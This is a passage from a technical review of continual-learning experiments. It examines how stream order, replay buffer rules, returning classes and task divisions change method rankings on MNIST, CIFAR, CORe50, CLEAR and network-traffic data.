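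*From STDP to SIGReg* (2026) also compares ordered and random streams, but it uses the order to determine which images are paired. Its ordered stream arranges MNIST in blocks of one digit and goes through all ten digits ten times per epoch. It pairs neighbouring images, so most pairs show the same digit, and then shuffles the pairs before training. The network therefore never trains on a long run of one digit, and a good result on the ordered stream would not be evidence that it can retain a digit that never returns.

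Shi, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, apply the argument about order to spiking networks in general. They say that standard benchmarks with shuffled data reward fast fitting to a fixed dataset and hide spiking networks' advantage in retention. This is their reply to critics, who often say that spiking networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on such benchmarks.

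Spiking and ordinary networks of matched size were trained with the same backpropagation-based procedure, over five random seeds. Tests covered five datasets, including CIFAR-100 in 20 stages of five classes, without revisiting earlier data. The spiking networks did better in all three usual scenarios, and their lead in the class-incremental one grew as more classes were added. On MNIST with rearranged pixels, the ordinary networks often learned a new task faster but forgot more of the old ones.

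Shi and colleagues then added features of spiking networks to ordinary ones to see which mattered. Silencing weakly active units throughout the network improved retention, but doing so at only one stage helped little or not at all. Giving units a memory of their recent activity helped only in combination with sparse activity. Cutting the spiking networks to a single time step, which stopped voltage from building up, markedly reduced performance. These results suggest that both sparse activity and changes over time contribute to the spiking networks' advantage.

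Two aspects of the experiment limit what it shows about the ranking. For CIFAR-100, the networks received features from CLIP, a large image model already trained on other data, instead of raw pixels, so the stages tested whether a small network could keep its classes apart using fixed features. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work for the claim that ordinary networks outperform spiking ones on shuffled data. Training their own matched pairs on the same images in shuffled order would show whether the ranking reverses or whether the spiking networks are better on these features in either order.

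## Replay methods tested under four stream orders

In their 2018 paper on ExStream, a replay method for ordinary networks trained with labels, Hayes and colleagues provide a more neutral comparison than the spiking-network papers do. They also tested several older rules for choosing which examples to store, and the ranking of those rules changed with the stream order.

### Four orders, one pass

Hayes and colleagues had in mind a robot that learns to recognise objects from video. Video can be grouped by class or by individual object, so they arranged the same images in four ways:

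- **Shuffled:** all images in random order.
- **By class:** one class after another, with the images of each class in random order. This is the consecutive protocol with one class per task.
- **By instance:** short videos of individual objects, such as one mug, then a hat, then a different mug. Classes return but objects do not.
- **By instance within class:** every video of every mug, then every video of every hat.

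Two of the datasets, iCub World 1.0 and CORe50, consist of videos of handheld objects in ten classes, with about 600 training images per class. The third, CUB-200, has about 30 training photographs for each of 200 bird species. It contains no video, so it is used only in the first two orders.

The learner sees each image once and updates after every image. A ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 features and stays fixed. Only a small classifier network on top of it learns, so the experiment tests whether the classifier retains its classes but does not cover forgetting in the features.

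The scores are ratios to an offline baseline, averaged over the run and then over several buffer sizes. The buffers held 2 to 256 examples per class for the objects and 2 to 16 for the birds.

### How each buffer decides what to keep

Each class has its own buffer with room for b examples. When an image arrives, the learner updates the buffer for its class and then trains on the contents of all the buffers. The storage rules differ only in what they do once a buffer is full. Suppose a buffer has room for three examples, each with a single feature. The values 1, 2 and 8 arrived in that order, and the next value is 9.

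| Rule | What it does when the buffer is full | Buffer after 9 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out queue | Discards the oldest example and stores the new one | 2, 8, 9 |
| Reservoir sampling | Replaces a stored example with probability b/M, where M is the length of the stream | Usually still 1, 2, 8 |
| Online k-means | Averages the new example into the nearest stored one | 1, 2, 8.5 |
| ExStream | Averages the two closest stored examples and puts the new one in the free slot | 1.5, 8, 9 |

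Online k-means and ExStream count how many images each stored average represents and use those counts as weights in later averages. Two other clustering methods, CluStream and HPStream, add a new example to the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise start a new cluster. To make room, CluStream either merges the two closest clusters or deletes the one that has gone longest without an update, while HPStream always deletes. HPStream also measures distance on only some of the features. Hayes and colleagues tested one version that used half of the features and another that used three-quarters, and these two versions bring the number of memory-limited methods to seven.

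### The queue drops to last place

The first two columns below average all three datasets, and the last two average the two video datasets.

| Method | Shuffled | By class | By instance | By instance within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExStream | 0.898 | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.926 |
| Queue | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| Online k-means | 0.858 | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.904 |
| HPStream, three-quarters of features | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.931 | 0.899 |
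| HPStream, half of features | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| Reservoir sampling | 0.816 | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.851 |
| CluStream | 0.777 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.717 |
| No buffer | 0.486 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.324 |
| Full replay (stores everything) | 0.971 | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.006 |

The queue ranks second of the seven methods on shuffled data and last on class-ordered data, while online k-means rises from third to first. Both methods are older than the study, so researchers favouring their own design can't explain this reversal.

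The reversal comes from the two video datasets. On these alone, the queue falls from first place on shuffled data to last on class-ordered data. On CUB-200, the bird dataset, the queue scored 0.703 shuffled and 0.702 by class, and online k-means scored 0.768 and 0.769. Overall, online k-means leads the better version of HPStream by only 0.005 on class-ordered data, and ExStream leads in the other three orders.

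Rankings within a column are more reliable than differences between columns, because the early tests in a class-ordered run cover only a few classes and are therefore easier.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the queue does well on shuffled data because storing each image as it arrives, then training on a random mix, is very close to ordinary training. Every class keeps arriving, so every queue keeps being updated. In a class-ordered stream, a queue stops changing when its class ends. A 16-example queue for mugs then holds only the last 16 of about 600 images, and the network trains on those until the stream ends. An online k-means buffer also stops changing, but its 16 averages draw on all the mug images.

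This would also explain why the queue does worst when the stream is ordered by instance within class. In iCub, which has about 200 consecutive frames per object, the last 16 images of a class then all show the same object. Like the queue, ExStream keeps the newest image, but it compresses older images instead of discarding them. The choice of rule mattered most when the buffers were small.

### When there was nothing to forget

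The network without a buffer did badly for different reasons on different datasets. On CORe50 it scored 0.808 on shuffled data, so one pass was enough to learn most of the material, and the drop to 0.324 on class-ordered data came from the order. A network that always predicted the current class would score about the same on class-ordered data. It would be right on all of the classes seen so far at the first stage, half at the second and a tenth at the last, for an average of 0.29. The score divides this by an offline accuracy below 1, which raises it slightly.

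On CUB-200 the same method scored 0.034 on both the shuffled and the class-ordered streams. The network hardly learned the birds even from the shuffled stream, so the low class-ordered score is not by itself evidence of severe forgetting. The score is a ratio to the offline baseline's accuracy of 69.57%, so 0.034 corresponds to an accuracy of about 2.4%, where guessing would give 0.5%. CUB-200 and CORe50 each have about 6,000 training images, but CUB-200 has 20 times as many classes, and one pass through the images was not enough to learn them.

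The exact match between the two bird scores is partly a coincidence, since a network that always named the current species would also score about 0.03. The experiment therefore can't show how much the network would have forgotten if it had learned the birds properly.

A later study of the same four orders contains a similar failure that is easy to miss. In *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning*, Banerjee, Verma and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on fixed image features and averaged the results over ten arrangements of the data. On CIFAR-10, their network without replay scored 0.1175 on the shuffled stream and 0.3447 on the class-ordered stream. The offline baseline averaged 85.09% in the shuffled test, so 0.1175 corresponds to an accuracy of 10%, which is no better than guessing. The class-ordered score is higher because the early tests cover fewer classes and the network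 starts with ordinary training on the first two. Other methods did well with the same features, so the failure must come from how this network trained on them.

### What full replay restores

Full replay stores every image and retrains on the whole collection after each new one. Each round of training therefore mixes all the classes seen so far, even when the stream is ordered. Full replay scored 0.971 on shuffled data and 0.987 on class-ordered data, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that it stops catastrophic forgetting.

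Full replay also lets the model train on each image more than once. With 6,000 images, replaying everything stored after each arrival means presenting about 18 million examples, an average of 3,000 presentations per image. On the shuffled bird stream, full replay raised the score from 0.034 to 0.951. That stream had no class order to undo, so the gain came from repetition. On class-ordered CORe50, where full replay raised the score from 0.324 to 1.001, mixing and repetition both helped. Mixing probably contributed more, since a single shuffled pass with no buffer already reached 0.808.

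Under full replay, the first image in the stream comes up about 6,000 times and the last only once. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that task order affects forgetting even under full replay. Starting with tasks that have a stronger signal makes later tasks easier to learn and reduces forgetting of earlier ones.

### Replay against running averages

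In *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, Hayes and Kanan (2022) compared replay with classifiers that hardly depend on the order of the data. They describe shuffled data as the best case and data sorted by category as the worst. They used fixed features from five compact image networks, and each learner trained a single layer on top, one image at a time. The largest dataset, Places-365, has 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. The table gives final accuracy averaged over the five networks.

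| Method | Shuffled | By class |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, 20 stored examples per class | 44.1% | 32.3% |
| Plain network | 44.0% | 2.9% |
| Replay, 2 stored examples per class | 43.4% | 20.7% |
| SLDA | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Nearest class mean | 33.9% | 33.9% |

Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) is the kind of classifier that RanDumb uses on top of its random features. At the end of the stream, replay with 20 examples per class was 4.8 points more accurate than SLDA on shuffled data and 7.0 points less accurate on class-ordered data. Because both results are final accuracies, the two orders can be compared directly, although Hayes and Kanan ran each order only once on this dataset because of its size.

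Replay scored barely higher than the plain network on shuffled data, because one pass through so many images was enough. But on Places-LT, a version with only 62,500 training images spread very unevenly over the classes, replay scored 31.4% on shuffled data and the plain network scored 20.4%. As with the birds, stored examples can help by allowing more training as well as by preventing forgetting.

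Hayes and Kanan rank methods by the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either score is low. On Places-365, the harmonic mean is 39.3 for SLDA, 37.3 for replay with 20 examples per class, and 5.4 for the plain network.

### How well the rankings held up

Loo, Liew and Wermter (2023) repeated this protocol in *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* to test their own method. On Places-365, the plain network's score again fell sharply, from 25.1% on shuffled data to 0.4% on class-ordered data. But this time SLDA beat replay under both orders. It scored 38.7% on each, while replay scored 31.5% on shuffled data and 27.1% on class-ordered data.

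SLDA's accuracy was close to its earlier figure, but the plain network and replay did much worse on shuffled data than they had for Hayes and Kanan. Those two methods depend on settings such as a learning rate, which SLDA does not have, so different settings may explain why the reversal disappeared. Loo and colleagues also report that nearest class mean fell from 33.1% to 30.7%, which should be impossible for running averages. The five figures behind the 30.7% score are identical to those for Places-LT, so it looks like a copying error.

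Banerjee and colleagues found that the ranking of five replay methods changed greatly between shuffled and class-ordered streams. GDumb, which retrains from a stored sample before each test, came last on all four datasets when they were shuffled, but first on three and second on the other when they were ordered by class. Banerjee and colleagues do not count it as a winner because retraining breaks the single-pass rule. Easier early tests may have helped it on class-ordered data, since a store of 1,000 images holds more examples per class when few classes have appeared.

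The paper's own method, CIOSL, came first among the single-pass methods in every order, but its settings varied with the order. On shuffled streams it chose stored examples at random, and on the others it chose the examples the network was most and least certain about. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, random choice scored higher than the certainty rule when the data were shuffled (0.964 against 0.958) but lower when they arrived class by class (0.864 against 0.917).

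ExStream's advantage on video did not hold under every stream order. Banerjee and colleagues compared it on iCub with TinyER, which replays examples from a small store. TinyER scored higher on shuffled data (0.959 to 0.924), but ExStream scored higher when the stream was ordered by instance within class (0.873 to 0.822). ExStream averages similar examples, which saves the most space when many neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

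Newer methods did better than ExStream by training more of the network. REMIND (Hayes, Kafle and colleagues, 2019, *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*) stores compressed features from the middle of an image network and trains the layers above them. CSSL (Wolfe and Kyrillidis, 2022, *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks*) trains the whole network and varies the images heavily during replay. Wolfe and Kyrillidis tested these methods on CORe50 under the same four orders and averaged the results over ten arrangements of each order.

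When all the methods started from networks trained on ImageNet, a version of REMIND with extra layers came first of seven on shuffled data (0.994) and fifth on class-ordered data (0.961). CSSL with its largest buffer came third on shuffled data (0.976) and first on class-ordered data (0.986). These differences are small, and three of the seven entries are CSSL with different buffer sizes. ExStream came last in all four orders, even with room to store the whole dataset.

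Without ImageNet training, CSSL led under every stream order, scoring at least 0.977, while no other method exceeded 0.741. The other methods had to learn their features from only 1,200 images and then freeze most of the network, which was a serious handicap even on shuffled data.

### Recent studies of what to store

Recent work on replay more often compares methods or class orders within class-ordered streams. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) compares rules for choosing which Split CIFAR-100 examples to store. With a buffer of 100 images, random selection scored 21.9% and the proposed rule 33.4%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 51.3% and 58.4%, so the choice of rule again mattered more when the buffer was small.

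*Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) compares ways of choosing which stored examples to replay. Training makes a single pass over the data and replays only eight stored examples with each batch of 32 new ones. According to the paper, its accuracies describe this restricted setting and do not reproduce results published under other training protocols.

A class's position in the stream also affects accuracy less predictably than simple forgetting would suggest. *Class Incremental Learning for Algorithm Selection* (2025) trained models on two pairs of classes in turn. In five streams, accuracy on one class fell by as much as 14% when its pair came second, usually while accuracy on the other class in the pair rose. The expected result was that each pair would do better when it came second.

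A storage rule may score better on a class-ordered stream because it protects old classes or because it selects better training examples, which would help under any order. Running the same buffers on shuffled data would help separate these explanations.

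## What happens when old classes or stored examples are allowed back

In the strictest form of the consecutive protocol, old classes never return in the stream and the network may not store old examples. An experimenter can lift either restriction alone, changing the stream by letting old classes return or changing the learning system by letting it store examples.

### A thousand short tasks from the same classes

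Lesort and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network, with no protection against forgetting, would gradually learn all the classes if they kept returning. In their basic set-up, each task contained two classes drawn at random from a dataset such as MNIST. They trained the network on those two, then tested it on all ten without indicating which two it had just trained on. Runs lasted 500 tasks for MNIST and two similar datasets, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

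The MNIST experiments compared the two most common training procedures, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to each new one, and Adam also gives every weight its own step size. Over the first few tasks, neither procedure built up any knowledge, and accuracy depended only on the latest task. Over hundreds of tasks, most of the accuracy curves climbed quickly to about the 99% reached with shuffled training, and the network forgot less and less from one task to the next.

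Knowledge built up more dependably when gradient descent ran without momentum, which carries the direction of one task's updates into the next, and with the softmax computed only over the current task's classes. With both changes, knowledge built up at every learning rate tried. Adam and gradient descent with momentum could work without the softmax restriction, but their success depended more on the settings.

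In another experiment, Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then on a series of distracting tasks with other classes and scrambled pixels. Even when the original task came back every five tasks, accuracy on it collapsed between visits. They then retrained the network on the original task for one epoch (a single pass through its data) before testing it. Measured this way, accuracy fell only slowly if the task was not repeated and tended to rise if it was. With repetition, the network was becoming easier to retrain even though, judged by the ordinary score, it had forgotten the task completely. Hetherington and Seidenberg had found similar savings in retraining their arithmetic network.

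How often a class returned greatly affected accuracy. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, some classes appeared in most tasks and others rarely did. The table gives average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks for a narrow network and one 16 times as wide.

| How often the class appeared | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 task in 10 | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
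| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first row overstates retention, because a frequent class is often part of the task the network has just learned. The second row is better evidence. A network that learned each current class to 80% and forgot everything else would average at most 8% in that row, and both networks scored higher. The last row covers classes that came up about once or not at all in 1,000 tasks, as in the consecutive protocol. The network could not classify them by the end, which is consistent with the strict test's results for classes that do not come back.

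However, removing old classes did little damage by itself. In a run on CIFAR-10, Lesort and colleagues removed five of the ten classes after 500 tasks and kept training on the other five. The network forgot the missing classes slowly, over several hundred tasks, and the widest network hardly forgot them at all. In a second run, the network trained on five classes for 500 tasks and then on the other five, and the switch disrupted it much as in an ordinary consecutive test. New classes therefore did more harm than the disappearance of old ones, but the consecutive protocol can't separate these effects because every old class disappears just as a new one arrives.

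Accuracy also depended on which classes appeared in the same task, and it was lower when only some of the possible pairs occurred. A network that never trains on fours and nines together gets little direct training in telling them apart. With one digit per task, no two classes would appear together, and a softmax restricted to the current class would give the network nothing to learn. The most reliable version of the method therefore can't run on the single-digit streams used in work on spiking networks, even if the digits return.

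### Whether recurrence is just replay

A supporter of the strict rule can reply that recurrence is a weak form of replay in which the environment chooses the examples. This is right about the effect on the weights. In the two-input example, each return of input A repaired the damage done by B, whether A came from a camera or from memory.

In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) agree that replay imitates natural repetition but consider the two fundamentally different. A learner can decide what to replay and how often, but it can't control what the environment repeats. Replay also repeats identical data, whereas a mug seen again in a kitchen will usually be at a new angle or in different light.

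This second difference hardly applies to the experiments by Lesort and colleagues, where the same images came back each time. In a sequence of 1,000 two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, each class appears about 200 times, so with one pass per task the network trains on each image about 200 times. Part of the gain must come from this extra training. Randomly distorting the images each time they returned slowed the learning but did not stop it.

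The recurrence of old classes in the stream takes up no memory on a device, but the device can't make a class appear more often when it becomes rare.

### Streams between the two extremes

Hemati and colleagues wrote two programs that generate streams with any amount of repetition from an ordinary dataset. The first divides each task into K slots and fills each slot with images of one class. With MNIST and five tasks, K = 2 gives Split MNIST, K = 4 puts each digit in two tasks, and K = 10 puts every digit in all five. Every image goes into exactly one slot, so a gain from higher K can't come from showing images from earlier tasks again.

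They used this program to compare methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As repetition increased, replay lost much of its lead, although the other methods needed a great deal of repetition to catch up. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which stores no images, gained the most. While it learns new classes, it uses distillation, which penalises changes in the outputs that the network gave before the task began. LwF overtook replay on Tiny ImageNet. EWC gained little from its penalty on weight changes. A weak penalty worked best, and a strong one lowered accuracy to that of a plain network.

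The second program sets when each class first appears and gives it a fixed probability of returning in every later task. A probability of 0 gives the standard test, in which each class appears in only one task, and a probability of 1 brings back every class seen so far in every task. The program can draw the same image more than once, so a stream can be any length. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) describes a research challenge that used this program.

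Hemati and colleagues found that when old classes returned with a probability of 0.2, a plain network was about 25 points behind replay after 100 tasks but only 7 points behind after 500. Early in the stream, the plain network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was absent, but later the drops became smaller.

A different kind of storage works better when some classes return less often than others. In one test, 30% of the CIFAR-100 classes had a one-in-ten chance of returning in each task, and the rest returned every time. The networks could store 2,000 images.

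| Method | All classes | Classes absent from the current task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 51.1% | 16.7% |
| Replay, equal space per class | 55.3% | 34.5% |
| Replay, more space for rare classes | 57.8% | 44.7% |

Reservoir sampling reproduces the stream's class imbalance in the buffer, so most of the stored examples come from classes that will reappear in the stream anyway. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 28.1%, slightly below the plain network's 29.1%. Giving rare classes more space in the buffer raised accuracy to 30.4%.

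Lesort and colleagues used a similar idea to limit computation. They replayed only classes that returned about once every 10 to 100 tasks, leaving out those that returned often enough to be remembered without replay and those too rare to justify the extra training. This added 21% to the amount of training, whereas replaying every old class would have made the total almost nine times as large. Selective replay also worked better than replaying random classes with the same amount of computation.

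In a stream with blurred boundaries, each task has its main classes plus a few examples from others. One could make such a stream from Split MNIST by moving a tenth of each digit's images into the other tasks, so that a few fours appear among the eights and nines. Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning*, a survey of ways to update large models efficiently, consider such streams more realistic than strictly ordered ones because new tasks often share classes with old ones.

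Rainbow Memory is a replay method for these streams. It makes several altered copies of an image and checks how consistently the network labels them. If seven of ten copies get the same label, the image has an uncertainty of 0.3. The method stores images from across the range of uncertainty, so the buffer holds both typical examples and ones close to the border with another class.

### Photographs in order of upload

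In CLEAR, the collection of dated Flickr photographs, every class returns in every period. Lin and colleagues cut a sequence of 7.8 million photographs into 11 parts of about 700,000 each, rather than into calendar years. They used the first part, without labels, to train a network that extracts features. Each of the other ten has 300 labelled images per category, including a background category for everything else.

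After each period, they tested the networks on new photographs from that period, the next one and the earlier ones. The first three methods in the table trained a whole network from random weights. The last trained only a linear classifier on the pre-trained features, and its buffer held only the most recent period's worth of images.

| Method | Same period | Next period | Earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|
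| EWC | 76.6% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| LwF | 77.8% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Replay | 77.3% | 75.6% | 79.3% |
| Linear classifier, recent images only | 91.6% | 90.5% | 91.7% |

A test drawn from the training period overestimates how well a model will do in use. The overestimate was between 1.7 and 2.8 points for networks trained from random weights, across all the methods tested, and between 0.5 and 1.2 points for linear classifiers on pre-trained features. The overestimate grows as the model gets older. One classifier scored 90% on the first labelled period, which it had trained on, and 82% on the last.

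Testing on the next period also leaves more data for training. Each period's photographs can be used first for testing and then for training, so 30% of them no longer need to be held back. With the extra training images, EWC's accuracy on the next period rose from 74.3% to 77.1%. However, no unseen photographs remain from earlier periods, so this version of the test can't measure forgetting.

The version of CLEAR with held-back images could measure forgetting, and it showed almost none. All four methods did about as well on earlier periods as on the current one, or better. The linear classifier is the most informative case because it had neither old images nor any other protection against forgetting. But only its last layer could change, and every category appeared in every period. CLEAR therefore can't show whether a network would still recognise cameras after a long period of seeing only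 buses.

Storing recent images also worked better here than storing a uniform sample of everything seen so far, scoring 90.5% on the next period compared with 88.8%. A queue of recent images had come last in the class-ordered streams of Hayes and colleagues. Discarding old images is harmless, and even useful, when new images of every class keep arriving.

### Training from the stored sample alone

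A high score with replay might come from what the network learned during the stream or simply from the examples in its buffer. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested this with GDumb ("Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner"), a deliberately crude method that learns nothing until it has to make a prediction.

The sampler gives each class seen so far an equal share of the memory. It stores a new image if that image's class is below its share, first deleting a random image from the largest class if the memory is full. With room for 500 images, it holds about 250 of each class after the first task of Split CIFAR-10 and about 50 of each at the end. Before each test, a new network trains from random weights on the stored images only.

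The table compares GDumb with ordinary replay and with the method of Aljundi and colleagues, which replays the stored examples whose predictions the next update would worsen most. For all three methods, a prediction could be any of the ten classes.

| Dataset and images stored | GDumb | Aljundi and colleagues | Ordinary replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 35.0% | 29.8% | 27.5% |
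| CIFAR-10, 500 | 45.8% | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 61.3% | 47.6% | 41.3% |

With 500 stored images, GDumb trains on only 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. If another method trains on all 50,000 images and still scores lower, its accuracy isn't evidence that it learned anything useful from the stream. For that, it would at least have to score higher than a new network trained only on its own buffer.

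Some replay methods beat GDumb when they can go over each task repeatedly. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb ended at 24.1%, while iCaRL and BiC reached 42.9% and 46.9%. Twenty images per class are very few for training a network from scratch, as GDumb does, so the other two benefited from what they had learned from the rest of the data. In a different test, the network first learned 50 classes together and then more classes one at a time. There, GDumb averaged 58.4%, more than 11 points above both iCaRL and BiC, and one version of PODNet, a method designed for many small tasks, reached 61.4%.

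GDumb also did well on a stream with blurred task boundaries and unequal numbers of images per class. It scored 88.9% on MNIST with 300 stored images, the same as on the ordinary split. This is expected, because GDumb rebalances its sample and ignores the order in which images arrive. The best competing method scored 78.0% on the blurred stream and 82.6% on the ordinary one. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania note that the usual forgetting score does not work on blurred streams, because no task has a clear end.

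*Rehearsal revealed* (2021), a study of why replay works, questions whether GDumb counts as continual learning at all, since nothing learned in one task helps with the next. On CLEAR, GDumb scored 66.0% on photographs from the same period, the lowest of all the methods, while ordinary replay with an equally large buffer scored 77.3%. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because the categories change so gradually that the network GDumb throws away would still have been useful. GDumb may therefore do well on split datasets partly because their tasks offer little to carry over.

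GDumb's training is also more intensive than a single pass through the data. In further tests with a different network and 500 CIFAR-10 images, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania found that accuracy rose from 28.4% after eight passes through the memory to 47.5% after 512. Those 512 passes amount to 256,000 image presentations, about five times as many as one pass through the full training set. Training once at the end is still fast. In one timing, GDumb took 60 seconds, while the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which solves an optimisation problem at each update, took 5,238 seconds. But a robot that has to answer questions all day would need to retrain repeatedly or answer from an outdated network.

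### Everything in storage, too little time to use it

Two later studies led by Prabhu limit computation and let every method store all the data it has seen. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues now describe GDumb as "degenerate but well-performing" and say it resulted from tests that do not limit computation at each step.

Under the fixed budgets, methods that needed extra calculations made fewer updates. Distillation, for instance, also runs an old copy of the network, so it made 267 updates while simple replay made 400. Simple replay trained on random stored images, with equal numbers per class. In the first two streams below, the network had already been trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and had to learn 1,000 more. The figures are accuracies averaged over 20 steps.

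| Stream | Simple replay | Replay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, shuffled | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| New ImageNet classes, one group after another | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Photographs of landmarks, in upload order | 35.7% | 26.4% |

When both methods could draw on all the old data, simple replay won by about one point whether the new classes arrived shuffled or in groups. The update budget mattered much more. On the landmark photographs, the final gap was 11.4 points with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points with 400.

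Storing old data does not by itself prevent forgetting. A method that trained only on the newest images completely forgot the original ImageNet classes, although all 1.2 million images of those classes were available to it.

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Their biggest dataset has 39 million photographs in upload order, and the learner has to predict where each was taken. Five established methods could replay any past image but were limited to one small update for each new batch, and they forgot nearly everything from earlier in the stream. Their results were close to those from an earlier study that limited memory to 40,000 images.

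A system that stopped training the network worked better. It used a fixed, pre-trained network to turn each photograph into 256 numbers, which it stored with the label. To classify a new photograph, it found the most similar stored ones and took a vote among their labels. On photographs set aside to measure retention, this was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the established methods. A store of examples, like a running average, ends up essentially the same whatever order the examples arrive in. But the method needs good features from the start, and Prabhu, Cai and colleagues say it may not suit problems where none are available.

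They also estimate that a system watching video continuously at 30 frames per second would need about 900 gigabytes a year for the stored numbers, at a cost of roughly $20. The price of enough phone storage for the 39 million photographs fell from $4 million in 2000 to $70 in 2022, but training a network on those photographs on a phone was still not feasible. If small devices are the reason for the strict rule, limiting computation is easier to justify than forbidding storage.

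### When never revisiting is a fact and when it is a rule

Researchers have not agreed on any one of these looser tests. Coleman and colleagues list repetition and blurred boundaries as variations on the standard test with separate classes. *LibContinual* (2025), by Li and colleagues, still defines continual learning by very limited access to earlier data and focuses on classes that do not overlap between tasks. The 2026 spiking-network papers also differ on whether to allow replay.

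Legal or contractual rules sometimes prevent a learner from revisiting its data. *FETCH* (2024), which combines GDumb's sampler with compressed storage, lists licensing and privacy as obstacles to keeping raw images. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, like Verwimp and colleagues, question whether deleting the images protects privacy, but a hospital or company required to delete them must still do so.

For MNIST, a complete ban on stored examples is hard to justify by memory limits. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) requires a learner to work within fixed limits on memory and computation at every step, but treats storing no raw data as desirable, not required. The 300 images with which GDumb reached 88.9% take up about 235 kilobytes, while the 156,800 input weights in SpikeDyn's smaller network need about 630 kilobytes at 32 bits each. At 4 bits each, as in *lpSpikeCon*, the weights need only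 about 78 kilobytes, less than the images, so memory is a somewhat stronger reason for a ban on the most resource-limited chips. GDumb also needs labels and the energy for a separate round of training, and such a device may have neither.

The rule that classes never return is the most artificial of the restrictions, because the experimenter shows the network old classes, such as zeros, again at the end of the stream and expects it to recognise them. A device would only need this ability if it met zeros again in use. If it learned without labels, as SpikeDyn and ASP do, it could also train on those zeros, but the experimenter switches learning off during the test.

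The strict protocol is therefore best understood as measuring how well a network does when an old class first comes back, before the network can relearn it. That matters a great deal for a drone that must recognise a power line on first sight after weeks over open country. It matters much less for a household robot that sees the same mugs every morning, where the results on recurring classes are a better guide. The strict test is still informative about the rarest objects in the house, because the networks that Lesort and colleagues trained retained almost nothing about classes that appeared in fewer than one task in a hundred.

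## Whether results depend on where the stream is divided into tasks

In a consecutive protocol, the experimenter decides where to divide the stream into tasks and which task comes first. The same ten digits could form ten tasks of one digit, five of two or two of five. If these choices affect which method performs best, a ranking of methods on consecutive digits partly reflects how the experimenter divided and ordered the stream.

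### Forty weeks of network traffic

Filat and colleagues tested this on their 40 weeks of internet traffic. The data come from a Czech university's provider and cover the 100 addresses with the densest data, in ten-minute steps. A network takes two days of traffic at an address as input and forecasts the average connection duration for the next ten minutes. The researchers divided the recording into about 31 tasks of 9 days, 9 tasks of 30 days or 6 tasks of 44 days, and trained the same network on each version with four methods.

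Each cell below gives the results for 9, 30 and 44 days, in that order. The errors are squared errors multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is the final error on an earlier task minus its lowest previous error, so lower is better. Backward transfer is the drop in a task's error since the model was trained on it, so higher is better.

| Method | Average error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
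| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

Plain fine-tuning forgot hardly anything with tasks of 9 or 30 days, but a great deal with tasks of 44 days. Replay had the best backward transfer at 9 and 30 days but ranked third of the four at 44. EWC had the highest average error at 9 days and the lowest at 44.

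The errors may not be on the same scale, however, because Filat and colleagues divided the value to be forecast by the largest value in each task's training data. A forecast that misses by 10 units has a squared error of 0.01 if that maximum is 100, but only 0.0025 if it is 200. One rough correction is to divide forgetting by the average error for the same division of the stream. For plain fine-tuning this gives 0.6%, 1.0% and 18.8%, so the jump at 44 days remains. Longer tasks also tend to contain higher peaks, which would make the scaled errors smaller. The scale cannot explain the changes in ranking, because it is the same for all four methods within each division.

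The rankings are also weakly supported, because Filat and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. At 30 days, the four average errors lie within 0.36 of one another. At 44 days the gaps are wider, but forgetting is averaged over only about five earlier tasks, so one badly forgotten task could account for most of the 5.71.

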